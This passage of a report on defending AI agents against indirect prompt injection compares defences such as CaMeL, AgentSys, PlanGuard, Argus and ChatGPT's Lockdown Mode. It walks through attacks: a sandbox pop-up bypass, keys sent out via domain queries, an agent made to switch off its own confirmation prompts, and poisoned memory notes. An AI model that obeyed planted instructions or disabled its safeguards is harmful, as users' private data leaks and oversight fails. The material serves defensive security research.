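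If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker needs 14 attempts for at least a 50% chance that one succeeds. At 1% the attacker needs 69, and at 0.1%, 693. Cutting the success rate to a tenth therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by about ten. This is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes a person an afternoon, but not if a program can send all of them overnight.

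The formula is often wrong for AI agents because repeated attacks on the same agent are not independent. Suppose one assistant in a hundred always obeys a certain email, perhaps because of how its owner set it up, and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the email a hundred times to one randomly chosen assistant also has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because an assistant that ignores it once will always ignore it.

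Real results fall between these extremes. Hofer and colleagues tested each of their 80 pairs of tasks 24 times against GPT-5. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once on about 69% of the pairs. They did so on 30%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, an independent 17.8% chance per attempt would have given an 86% chance of at least one success within ten attempts. The measured rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, which suggests that some scenarios were very hard to break.

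This protects users whose requests are resistant, but an attacker with many targets is no worse off, because the average number of victims stays the same. Dependence affects which users lose their data and how much the number of victims varies from one campaign to the next.

An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. In that case, the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. But the defender may also notice the early failures and respond.

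### Whether stopping 95% is a failing grade

Willison extends his complaint about 99% to the makers of filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, saying that 95% is also a failing grade in web security. How fair this criticism is depends partly on what the 95% measures.

A filter that blocks 95% of attacks would not be enough if it were the only protection for a firm's payroll file, whichever way the figure is meant. If 95% is the share of a fixed list of attacks that the filter blocks, it is a poor guide to how the filter will do against a determined attacker. PIGuard blocked all of the fixed attacks in one test but let through more than a quarter of the adapted ones. If each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 tries give an attacker about an even chance of getting through at least once. If 5% of users are vulnerable and the rest are safe, an attacker can reach the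 vulnerable ones by writing to everyone.

Willison's standard suits SQL injection because programmers have a complete fix for it and no good reason to accept a partial one. For an agent that has to read strangers' mail, a filter that stops 95% of attempts is much better than none, since it will stop most careless attackers.

His objection is strongest when a company uses the percentage to justify giving an agent more access. A spam filter that misses one message in twenty is still useful because each mistake wastes only a few seconds of the reader's time. The best current models may fail less often than that, even against attacks designed to beat them, but if an assistant can send the payroll file to anyone, a single successful attack can leak it.

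## What it costs to close the ways out

An assistant that cannot send anything cannot leak the payroll file, even if it follows planted instructions, but it also cannot answer Ines's customers. Any design can prevent leaks by doing less, so a fair test of a defence has to measure how much useful work the assistant can still do. IsolateGPT, a research design that keeps each application in its own sandbox, is an extreme case. In tests by Wen and colleagues, no attack succeeded against it, but it completed only 6.25% of its users' tasks, compared with 63.54% for the same model without protection.

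Protection can make the agent less useful to Ines in three ways. A task may become impossible because the harness has removed a tool it needs. The agent may fail more often, for instance because the model has to write its whole plan before it has seen any data. Or the agent may need her to approve some of the steps, which passes part of the work back to her. A better model can reduce the failures, but it cannot use a tool that the rules forbid.

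### Task completion on AgentDojo

Researchers often measure these costs on AgentDojo, a benchmark introduced with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests (*AgentDojo*, 2024). The tasks involve a simulated bank, a messaging service, travel bookings and an office. Wen and colleagues used it with GPT-4o mini to test a range of defences, including their own, AgentSys.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
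|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 1.3% |
| PIGuard | 43.3% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 0% |

These were fixed attacks, so the last column makes the defenses look stronger than they are, especially PIGuard, which did much worse against adapted attacks. *AutoDojo* reports that PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, cut task completion by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed text that the agent needed. Filters are easier to install than a new system design, but they don't necessarily let the agent complete more tasks.

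CaMeL, whose planner writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives, stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. *AutoDojo* also found that CaMeL reduced task completion the most on four of five models. The two studies share two authors, and both teams have designed rival defences, so neither team is neutral. However, the Microsoft researchers behind FIDES accept that the loss is real, and in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* they put it at up to 30% in the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES.

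CaMeL requires some extra preparation. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and work out its format. CaMeL's planner has to write the code for handling a result before the result arrives, so it needs a description of the format, which AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that adding these descriptions was necessary for reasonable performance and calls this a modest, one-time job.

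AgentSys does not need a fixed program, because its main agent can choose each step after worker agents have extracted the details it requested, such as a name and an email address. Its 0.8-point gain over the unprotected agent is less than one task out of 97, which suggests that AgentSys did not reduce performance on this test. Wen and colleagues suggest that shorter context windows helped the model focus on the task.

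With isolation alone, AgentSys completed only 56.1% of tasks. It completed more with two added models, one that checks the workers' own tool calls and one that strips suspicious instructions from a text so that a worker can try again. Both models can make mistakes. The main agent's calls do not go through the checker, and a returned value can still contain an attacker's text. If an attacker gets a false address into the "email" field, the main agent may use it. AgentSys regains usefulness by giving up the kind of guarantee that CaMeL offers.

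The figures also vary a good deal between studies. DRIFT, which plans from the user's request and lets a model approve changes to the plan, lost about 5 percentage points in Wen and colleagues' tests and 18 in *AutoDojo*, both with GPT-4o mini. *AutoDojo* used a different selection of tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Progent limits tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE generally accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace that value back to the user. Both lost at most 7 points in *AutoDojo*, and many businesses would accept losses of that size.

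### PlanGuard's false alarms

Gong and Deng (2026) measured how often a defence called PlanGuard blocks legitimate actions. A separate planner receives only the user's request and the available tools, and lists the actions the request should need. Software then blocks any call to a tool not on the list. If the tool is listed but the details of the call differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" where the planner wrote "last_week".

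The tests used 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, an older set of injection tests. Gong and Deng told the agent to obey any command it found, so that the model's own caution would not hide weaknesses in the defence. Attacks then succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. When PlanGuard required an exact match, it blocked 27.00% of legitimate actions in one group of tests and 38.01% in the other. When the second model judged the differences, the rates fell to 0.97% and 3.28%.

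As in AgentSys, most of the usefulness returned once a model could make some of the decisions. But that model also reads the agent's explanation of its action, which a planted instruction may have shaped, so the zero found in testing is not guaranteed. A low rate of false alarms also doesn't show that the agent finished its tasks. Gong and Deng acknowledge a harder problem with requests such as "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can predict a payment, but it cannot check the payee or the amount.

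### Work passed back to the user

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that researchers have been comparing the wrong things. They usually count a protected agent's task as a failure if it would have needed a person's approval, while the unprotected agent acts freely. Many real products already ask. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, reads files on its own but asks before most other actions. The Microsoft researchers therefore measure

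completion at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

Setting k to zero gives the share of tasks the agent finishes alone. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks alone. FIDES finished 50.1%, because its labels identify actions that are safe without approval. Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose model takes the security rules into account when planning, finished 59.1%.

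Prudentia can also have the user vouch for a text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the list once and the agent carries out the items. This saves nine interruptions, but the user has to notice anything in the email that should not be there, including text that the mail program does not display.

Closing the ways out has no downside for tasks that do not depend on what strangers have written. On WASP, where agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites, Prudentia stopped every attack without requiring any approvals. With GPT-4o, it completed 75.0% of the tasks on one site, compared with 64.6% for the ordinary agent, which the planted instructions often confused.

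These results depend on the assumption that a person approves every legitimate action and catches every attack. The comparison also favors protection because the baseline agent asks for approval before every consequential action. A company whose agent currently never asks for approval would see only new interruptions.

### What the benchmark tasks leave out

Xiang and colleagues point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or security policy partway through. A defence that made all six impossible would score only about six percentage points lower. Most tasks in such tests take three or four steps, and nothing breaks while the agent is working.

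Outside the tests, the services an agent relies on sometimes break or change. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service that has retired the address in the agent's plan. An ordinary agent would look up the new address, but an agent with a fixed plan would keep trying the old one.

A security rule can also suit the benchmark better than real work. In AgentDojo, CaMeL's rule for payments requires the recipient to come from the user. This would stop the agent from paying a bill that the user received by email, since the account details are in the bill. The rule also doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If a user asks the agent to repay a friend for flowers, and the agent looks up the price online, a malicious page could inflate the payment.

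AgentDojo's original tasks are also text only, so they do not cover agents that work from screenshots. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in some of AgentDojo's attack tests, the planted text replaces information the task requires, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could finish the task. Completion rates measured during attacks therefore reflect both the defence's effect and the missing information.

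AgentDojo is good evidence about short office tasks with predictable steps, but it probably understates how much fixed plans and strict rules hinder agents on longer work.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a protection of this kind, called Lockdown Mode, to ordinary customers. It introduced the setting in February 2026 for organisations on ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it to personal and smaller business accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the setting uses fixed rules to turn features off, without relying on the model to recognise an attack.

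With the setting on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages. An attacker can still put private data into a web address, but no request reaches the attacker's site. The setting also turns off agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user, and deep research, in which it compiles a report from many sources. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis, and answers may appear without images. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks shopping and personal finance features, as well as live connections to other services that conflict with its protections.

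According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not stop prompt injection. An instruction planted in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting works almost entirely on the last of the four stages of a leak.

OpenAI intends it for a small group of security-conscious people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. It is optional because it removes many of the features that make ChatGPT useful. OpenAI also thinks users should decide which risks to accept. Willison (2026) quotes Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, who says the loss of features is worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

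Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's labels support his inference. The company marks certain network features "Elevated Risk" because the industry has not yet fully dealt with their risks.

On a personal account, Ines would probably lose the live connection to her mailbox, and with it her morning summary. An organisation's administrator has finer control and could let her assistant read mail but not send it, so she would keep the summary and write the replies herself. Personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat, which makes it less disruptive. But they are most likely to do so for tasks that need an outside connection, and those are the tasks where data can leak.

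### The fault in HTML previews

On November 5, 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed a way to bypass Lockdown Mode. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the fault was in a feature that displays a web page inside a ChatGPT answer. ChatGPT ran such pages in a sandbox that should have stopped them from contacting other sites without the user's consent. It intercepted direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups. A page that got around the interception could open a window that was free of the sandbox's restrictions and could send out the contents of a chat.

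The attack could begin with a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT. In the desktop application it needed no click from the victim. OpenAI fixed the fault on September 18, about seven weeks before the disclosure.

Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concludes that controls on an AI system are only as strong as the application around it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the fault is evidence against architectural protection in general or only against OpenAI's version of it.

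Data escaped because one feature had a connection to the outside that Lockdown Mode did not control. The attack is therefore not evidence against the principle that controlling every such connection prevents leaks. An attacker also cannot get around the repair by rewording the attack.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an earlier route to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI closed that route on February 20, a week after it launched Lockdown Mode, and Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no sign that anyone had exploited it. Microsoft's Copilot sandbox had a similar hole.

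The fault also shows that a rule about one network cannot protect data that the product displays elsewhere. OpenAI had promised that browsing in Lockdown Mode would send no live requests out of OpenAI's network. But previews run in the user's application, so a pop-up could contact an attacker without breaking that promise.

The bypass is therefore only weak evidence against architectural protection, but it is a strong reason not to trust a product just because its design is sound on paper. In a product as large as ChatGPT, somebody has to keep checking that every action still goes through the monitor. OpenAI's help page warns that data may still escape through permitted apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

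### How a permitted service can carry data out

A destination allow-list is a less drastic restriction that lets the agent contact only approved addresses. Codex, which Lockdown Mode does not affect, has such a setting. An allow-list stopped all of Rahman and Kim's attacks.

A real attacker could try to use an address that is on the list, as researchers did with Bing in the Copilot leaks. A file-sharing site makes this simpler, because the list controls which company receives the data but not which of its customers can read it. If the firm approves the site so that the assistant can store documents on it, the attacker can open an account there and have the assistant put the payroll file in it.

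Codex also lets developers restrict the types of request the agent can make. Allowing only requests that fetch pages prevents ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests.

For people using Lockdown Mode, OpenAI recommends that administrators not allow any action that changes something in an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. Suppose Ines's assistant can edit her calendar, and a supplier can see one of the appointments. The supplier can read a note the assistant adds to that appointment, so the assistant could leak data without sending a message. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data directly, but it can give the assistant private data that then leaks through another app.

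An allow-list is therefore only as good as someone's knowledge of what each approved service does. Keeping track of this is manageable for a programming agent that needs two documentation sites and one source of software packages. It is much harder for an office assistant with a dozen connected apps. An allow-list does not suit an assistant that has to write to new customers, because nobody can approve their addresses in advance.

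### Why people approve requests without reading them

Asking users for approval might keep those customers, but users learn to stop reading the requests because attacks are rare. Suppose Ines receives 40 approval requests each working day, and one in 10,000 comes from an attack. She will see an attack about once every 250 working days, or roughly once a year. Until then, she could safely approve every request at a glance.

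*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls this confirmation fatigue. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), how well approval works depends on the workload, the screen design, the reviewer's familiarity with the task and how long they have been doing it. If approval has become a formality, the agent is in practice acting alone, even if company policy requires approval. The paper suggests testing reviewers by showing them proposals that contain a serious mistake and checking whether they notice. The test is harmless because software blocks the action either way.

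Even careful reading may not be enough because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes, what a person needs to know may not be in the action they are approving. For example, a request to send "prices.xlsx" to a customer looks routine, but if the assistant copied the payroll into that file three steps earlier, Ines would have to open the file to find out.

Software can also mishandle the user's answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents obey approvals and refusals, and found four publicly shared workflows for n8n, an automation tool, that carried out protected actions after the user had chosen "Reject". This is an ordinary bug that can be fixed in the usual way, but a user who relies on the button can't see it.

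User approval works best when requests are rare and show the exact message, the recipient and where the contents came from. It therefore works better alongside other restrictions than in place of them. A monitor that handles routine cases, for example, leaves fewer for the user to judge.

### Fewer approvals in programming agents

Programming agents have gone furthest in this direction because they may run hundreds of commands for one task. For example, Anthropic's limits on what Claude Code can access removed most of its approval requests.

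*Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that tracks where data came from and asks for approval only when a command might break a rule. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agent completed 181 of 267 runs, only 29 of which involved an approval request. It failed the other 86, but for 44 of them a more permissive set-up also failed the same task in all three attempts, so the protection probably didn't cause those 44 failures.

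On a separate set of office and research tasks, it failed 6 of 51 runs. Those tasks required the agent to trust something from outside, but it either declined to open a link in a GitHub issue that an outsider could have written or cut off network access for software it had downloaded from GitHub.

The trend shows that programmers want agents they can leave running unattended, and that companies think this is worth engineering effort. It is weaker evidence that people will give up security for convenience, because a good sandbox improves both. But it suggests that a defence that depends on constant approvals will not last, because users will approve everything or switch it off.

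### Which tasks are cheap to protect

How much an agent must give up for protection depends mainly on how much of the decision the user leaves to outside text. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks into three groups on this basis. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details. In the second, the user specifies the action but leaves a detail, such as the amount of a bill, to a document. In the third, the most open, the document determines the action itself. Fixed attacks on an unprotected GPT-4o mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open tasks and no more than 63.9% on the others.

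The same division applies to Ines's requests.

| Request | What outside text decides | Suitable protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise my unread mail" | The contents of the summary | Block sending and outside images | Almost none |
| "Send Ruth the price list" | Nothing | Fix the plan before reading any mail | Almost none |
| "Reply to the latest enquiry with the document it asks for" | The recipient and the document | Label who may read each document | Someone has to keep the labels correct |
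| "Pay the bill in this email" | The payee and the amount | Check against known suppliers, or ask her | An approval for each new supplier |
| "Deal with whatever has come in this morning" | The actions | Ask before each consequential step | Frequent approvals or unfinished work |

For the last kind of request, strict defences often protect the user by stopping the agent from doing the job. *AutoDojo* found that Progent and DRIFT frequently allowed only reading tools on such tasks. This kept the attack success rate at or below 11%, but it left the agent unable to deal with the morning's mail.

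Even this request may not need all three of Willison's dangerous conditions at once. The assistant could sort the mail in a session that cannot send anything, then propose a list of jobs for Ines to approve. Each approved job would run with only the access it needs. This would be somewhat less convenient for Ines, but she would keep most of the benefit.

The conditions are hardest to separate in jobs like customer service, where the agent must give outsiders private information in response to what they write. The agent's owner can still limit each session to the logged-in customer's account, so that a planted instruction cannot reach another customer's account. A browser agent that works across all of its user's logged-in sites has no such natural limit, and OpenAI suggests that people who cannot accept that risk turn the agent off.

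## Which other systems the conclusions apply to

The conclusions about Ines's assistant apply only to systems that also give one model private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Browser agents and email assistants do this, but many AI products lack at least one of the three. The drawbacks of protecting a system also depend on whether someone can decide its steps before it reads anything untrusted. Dongol's fence theorem, for example, covers only agents whose steps are decided in advance.

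| System | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Can the steps be fixed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | What the user types or pastes | Pasted text | Images and links in its answers | Yes |
| Offline summariser | The documents | The documents | None, if it shows plain text | Yes |
| Programming agent | Code, passwords and keys | Packages, bug reports, web pages | Commands and network connections | Rarely |
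| Browser agent | Every logged-in account | Every page | Every page | Rarely |
| Agent with lasting memory | As without memory, plus its notes | Also notes based on earlier reading | As without memory | Yes for some tasks, but old notes may be untrusted |
| Group of agents | Whatever any member can open | Whatever any member reads | Any member's | Sometimes, if one agent plans for the rest |

### Chatbots and document summarisers

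A chatbot without tools cannot search a mailbox, so it can leak only what is already in the conversation. If Ines pastes a stranger's email below her own notes, the model has both private data and untrusted content. The model cannot send anything itself, but the application that displays its answers might. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which ChatGPT's Mac application sent out data in the address of an invisible image. An application that displays only plain text cannot leak data this way.

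An offline summariser runs on the user's computer without a network connection. A planted instruction in a confidential tender might make the summary wrong, but the program cannot send the tender to anyone. It is protected in the same way as Dongol's fenced summariser, but doesn't need a fence. If another program automatically emails each summary to a list of people, however, the combined system can leak data.

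The model in either system may be as likely to follow a stranger's instructions as the one in Ines's assistant. David C's claim that language models are inherently confusable therefore applies to both systems, but the claim that they leak data mostly does not apply to either.

### Programming and browser agents

A programming agent usually meets all three conditions. It can read files that hold passwords and access keys, it reads text written by strangers, and it runs commands that can reach the network. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another attack, in which instructions hidden in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys and send them out in a domain name query. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but it mistakenly exempted one that makes domain name queries. As in the Copilot leaks, the model followed a stranger's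 instructions, and an ordinary gap in the software let the data out.

Programming agents can also sometimes change their own safeguards, a problem that an email assistant may not have. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Planted text could make the agent edit a settings file to turn off confirmation requests, then run a command the attacker chose.

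A browser agent can type into the pages it visits, so every page is both untrusted content and a possible route for leaking data. Foerster and colleagues found that a browser agent's steps are hard to fix in advance. The browser also runs other companies' software. For example, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another extension could forge a user's click in Claude for Chrome and have the assistant read her Gmail.

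A public competition gives the broadest evidence that the weakness extends beyond office assistants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people against 13 models, in scenarios where the agent called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The rates are a weak guide to what a skilled attacker could do now, because newer models have replaced those tested and the averages include many poor attempts. The success of the same strategies across scenarios is more informative, because it suggests that an attacker does not need a new idea for each kind of agent.

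### Several agents that exchange messages

Dividing work among several agents may remove the dangerous combination or only make it harder to see. Suppose one agent reads Ines's incoming mail, another looks up the firm's records and a third sends replies. No single agent meets all three of Willison's conditions, but if they exchange free text, a stranger's instruction can pass from the first to the second, and the payroll file from the second to the third. A developer therefore has to check whether the group as a whole meets all three conditions.

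Messages between agents are also worth checking, for example against declared formats, as in AgentSys, or by comparing claims with a log, as in Ghosh. But these checks protect the group only if its agents can't communicate another way, such as through a shared folder.

### Injections that wait in memory

Some assistants save notes about a user, such as her preferences and current projects, and add the relevant ones to the context window in later sessions. The model may write these notes, or a separate program may extract them from each conversation. Either way, text from a stranger's email can end up in the notes and affect what the assistant does long after the email has left the context window.

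*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An assistant without memory might leak one invoice, while one that saves the preference might leak every invoice from then on.

Persistent memory weakens any defence that treats each session separately. Dongol's monitor can safely restore the sending tool for a new task only because a fresh session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content. Memory carries some of that content into the next session. To keep the guarantee, the harness would have to stop the agent from saving notes after it reads untrusted content, or label those notes as untrusted and restrict the agent whenever it retrieves one. In the attack on ChatGPT's Mac application, planted instructions entered its memory, and the application then sent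 all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three steps of such an attack separately:

P(later success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, once saved) × P(acted on, once retrieved)

One set of tests tried to change agents' behavior by planting false notes in their memory, which a separate program managed. Planting succeeded least often with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 5.5% of attempts, and most often with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 82.5%. If the user later asked about a related subject, the memory program retrieved the note at least 94% of the time, and the agents then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. For Claude, multiplying the rates for the three steps (0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60) gives about 3%, which matches the lowest combined rate in the study. The highest was 66%. When the user asked about an unrelated subject, no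 combined rate was above 5%.

The false notes worked best when they looked like normal preferences or task requirements, much as Rahman and Kim's reworded attacks did. Notes meant to cause data leaks were among the harder ones to plant, so the rates for leaks alone are probably lower. Pulipaka and colleagues also planted notes through the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, succeeding in 24 of 25 cases on each. They picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but does not show how often an attack would work.

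Warnings in the assistant's standing instructions helped some models much more than others. The most carefully refined warning stopped every attempt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6, it cut the success rate of attempts on notes about preferences and beliefs to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted to the warning raised that rate to 64.6%.

How often an injection succeeds depends on the design of the agent's memory as well as on the model. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested five memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They planted one instruction in the first task of each series. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of the series. After another model refined the instruction for each system, the range was 30.1% to 71.0%.

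With Mem0, one of these systems, the refined instruction worked less often in the session where the agent read it (9.7%, down from 21.0%), but it took effect more often in a later session (39.8% of the series, up from 14.5%). A developer who measured only the usual attack success rate would have concluded that the attack had become weaker.

Planted notes can also multiply. When the agent acts on one, the memory system may save a record of the action as a new note containing the same instruction, so deleting the original may not be enough. A long history of harmless notes gives some protection because the system may retrieve those instead. With about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, the attack never took effect later with the system called Letta, but it did in 45.2% of the series with Memora.

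### Skills and tool descriptions

Agents also load some text that they are supposed to obey, such as skills and tool descriptions. Skills are written instructions that the user or her employer installs for a kind of task. A tool description explains what a tool does and how to call it. Instruction-data separation would not help if someone tampered with a tool description, as in Microsoft's example of the finance team, because the description counts as instructions.

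*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with web pages that load code from other sites. A browser can usually identify the address each piece of code came from and can confine that code. It is harder to establish where an agent's instructions came from, and the available limits on what they can make the agent do are unreliable. A web page's owner also chooses which code it loads, while people often give agents vague requests and expect them to find further instructions as they work.

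Installing a skill is therefore much like installing a program, and the same precautions make sense. Ines's firm could accept skills only from authors it trusts, and check any change before the agent loads it. A monitor could also limit each skill to the tools it needs, so that a malicious skill for formatting invoices could not send mail. The case for system design is stronger for skills than for email, because a developer can train a model to ignore instructions in an email, but the model has to follow the instructions in a skill to use it.

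### Protection in the operating system

A programming agent can open a file, start a program or contact a server only through a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, regardless of its model's output. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, a monitor that checks these requests on Linux. It works with an existing agent and any model. An attacker who rewords an injection still needs the kernel to carry out the same action.

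Argus takes the task only from what the user typed, so nothing the agent reads later can extend it. A language model lists the files and sites named in the task, and ordinary software discards any that do not appear word for word in what the user typed. The agent can work freely in its own folder. If it tries to send data over the network, change files elsewhere or delete older files, the kernel pauses the action until Argus authorises it.

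Argus also marks any process that opens a file of passwords or keys, and the mark spreads to other processes that receive data from it. Argus automatically allows a marked process to send data only to destinations named in the user's task. This catches an attack that reads a key in one step and uploads it in another. When Argus refuses an action, it stops the responsible process and its child processes, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

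All of this works without understanding the stranger's text. But legitimate tasks often need a site or file the user did not name. Argus sends those cases to a second language model, which can make mistakes. A stricter monitor could refuse them all, but the agent would fail at more tasks.

The tests ran 126 attack scenarios five times each. GPT-5.1 is the most useful model for judging Argus because, without protection, it failed every scenario in the groups below.

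| What the attacker tried to do | Scenarios in which GPT-5.1 still failed with Argus |
|---|---|
| Run a command | 0% |
| Steal passwords or keys | 26.7% |
| Misuse files through text in a local file | 53.3% |
| Extract information through a web page | 53.3% |
| Leak information through search results | 80.0% |

Argus did well against attacks that required something unusual, such as starting an unexpected program, but badly against those that used file reads, searches and web requests. These actions look much the same at the kernel level whether the user or the attacker prompted them. In the last three groups, between 53.3% and 80.0% of attacks also succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2.

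Kashyap and colleagues report that on average 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus running. This includes attacks that the models refused by themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 91.9% of attacks without any protection. Argus reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points, which is a better measure of what it adds. Task completion fell by less than one point, and no attack switched Argus off. However, only six scenarios tested its authorisation rules directly, and the attacks in half of them still succeeded on three of the four models.

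CaMeL stopped only 54.8% of the attacks on GPT-5.1 in these tests, although it had stopped every attack in Wen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. One reason may be that 15 of the scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts. The agent could also run almost any command, and writing a policy for commands is much harder than writing one for a short list of office tools. Results from one kind of agent may therefore not apply to another, even with the same defence.

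An operating system can do less to prevent leaks from Ines's assistant. Many office assistants run on the vendor's servers, so a monitor on her own computer would never receive their requests to open files or send mail. Even on the machine that runs the assistant, a proper reply and a stolen payroll file might leave through the same connection to the same mail server. To tell them apart, a monitor has to check the recipient and the attachment, which is easier in the application. Kashyap and colleagues also acknowledge that kernel requests alone do not reveal enough about a browser agent's actions, and that Argus cannot yet connect the actions of separate agents.

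### Leaks with no injection

Some leaks from AI services do not involve an agent's behaviour. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web links and working passwords or keys for accounts that held nothing of value. If anyone used one, Dragos knew that someone had read the prompt it came from. Moore (2026) announced in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that this had exposed break-ins at three companies that host AI models.

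*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hacked providers had known about the intrusion. In the largest, the attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys in them within hours. Dragos thinks they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. Some of the stolen prompts had a setting meant to stop the provider from keeping them, but Moore, the company's chief research officer, wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

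OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such hosts, dropped the three providers. It also removed the "zero data retention" label from 125 of its connections, some only as a precaution. Constantin reports that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

In these thefts, the attackers took the text from the computers processing it. No model followed a stranger's instruction, and no agent sent anything. A chatbot without tools would have been just as exposed as Ines's assistant, and neither CaMeL nor restrictions on the sending tool would have helped. The thefts are therefore not evidence about whether agents can resist prompt injection, although they are better evidence of criminal activity than any of the six product leaks. A firm can reduce this risk by choosing its provider carefully, running a model on its own computers or keeping secrets out of prompts.

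### A model with enforced separation

Much of the evidence about today's models would not apply to a future model in which text marked as data could never act as an instruction. That separation would be far more complete than ASIDE's. The success rates for planted instructions would be out of date, and Pant and colleagues' argument would not cover the new model. Ines's assistant could read a stranger's email and keep its sending tool, and she would have much less need to approve each message.

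The boundary would still depend on the harness marking text correctly, which Microsoft's software failed to do in SearchLeak. Memory would be harder to handle, because a program that condenses a stranger's email into a note produces new text. If the harness files that note under the user's preferences, the model will obey it. The mark of origin would have to survive every summary and later rewrite of the note.

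Malicious skills would also still work, because the harness would mark them as instructions. Requests such as "Deal with whatever has come in this morning" would remain difficult, because Ines wants the assistant to act on some of what strangers ask. The model could still treat a false claim as true, such as the one in the thief's email from Ruth's mailbox, so checking with Owen or limiting who may receive the payroll file would be as necessary as it is now.
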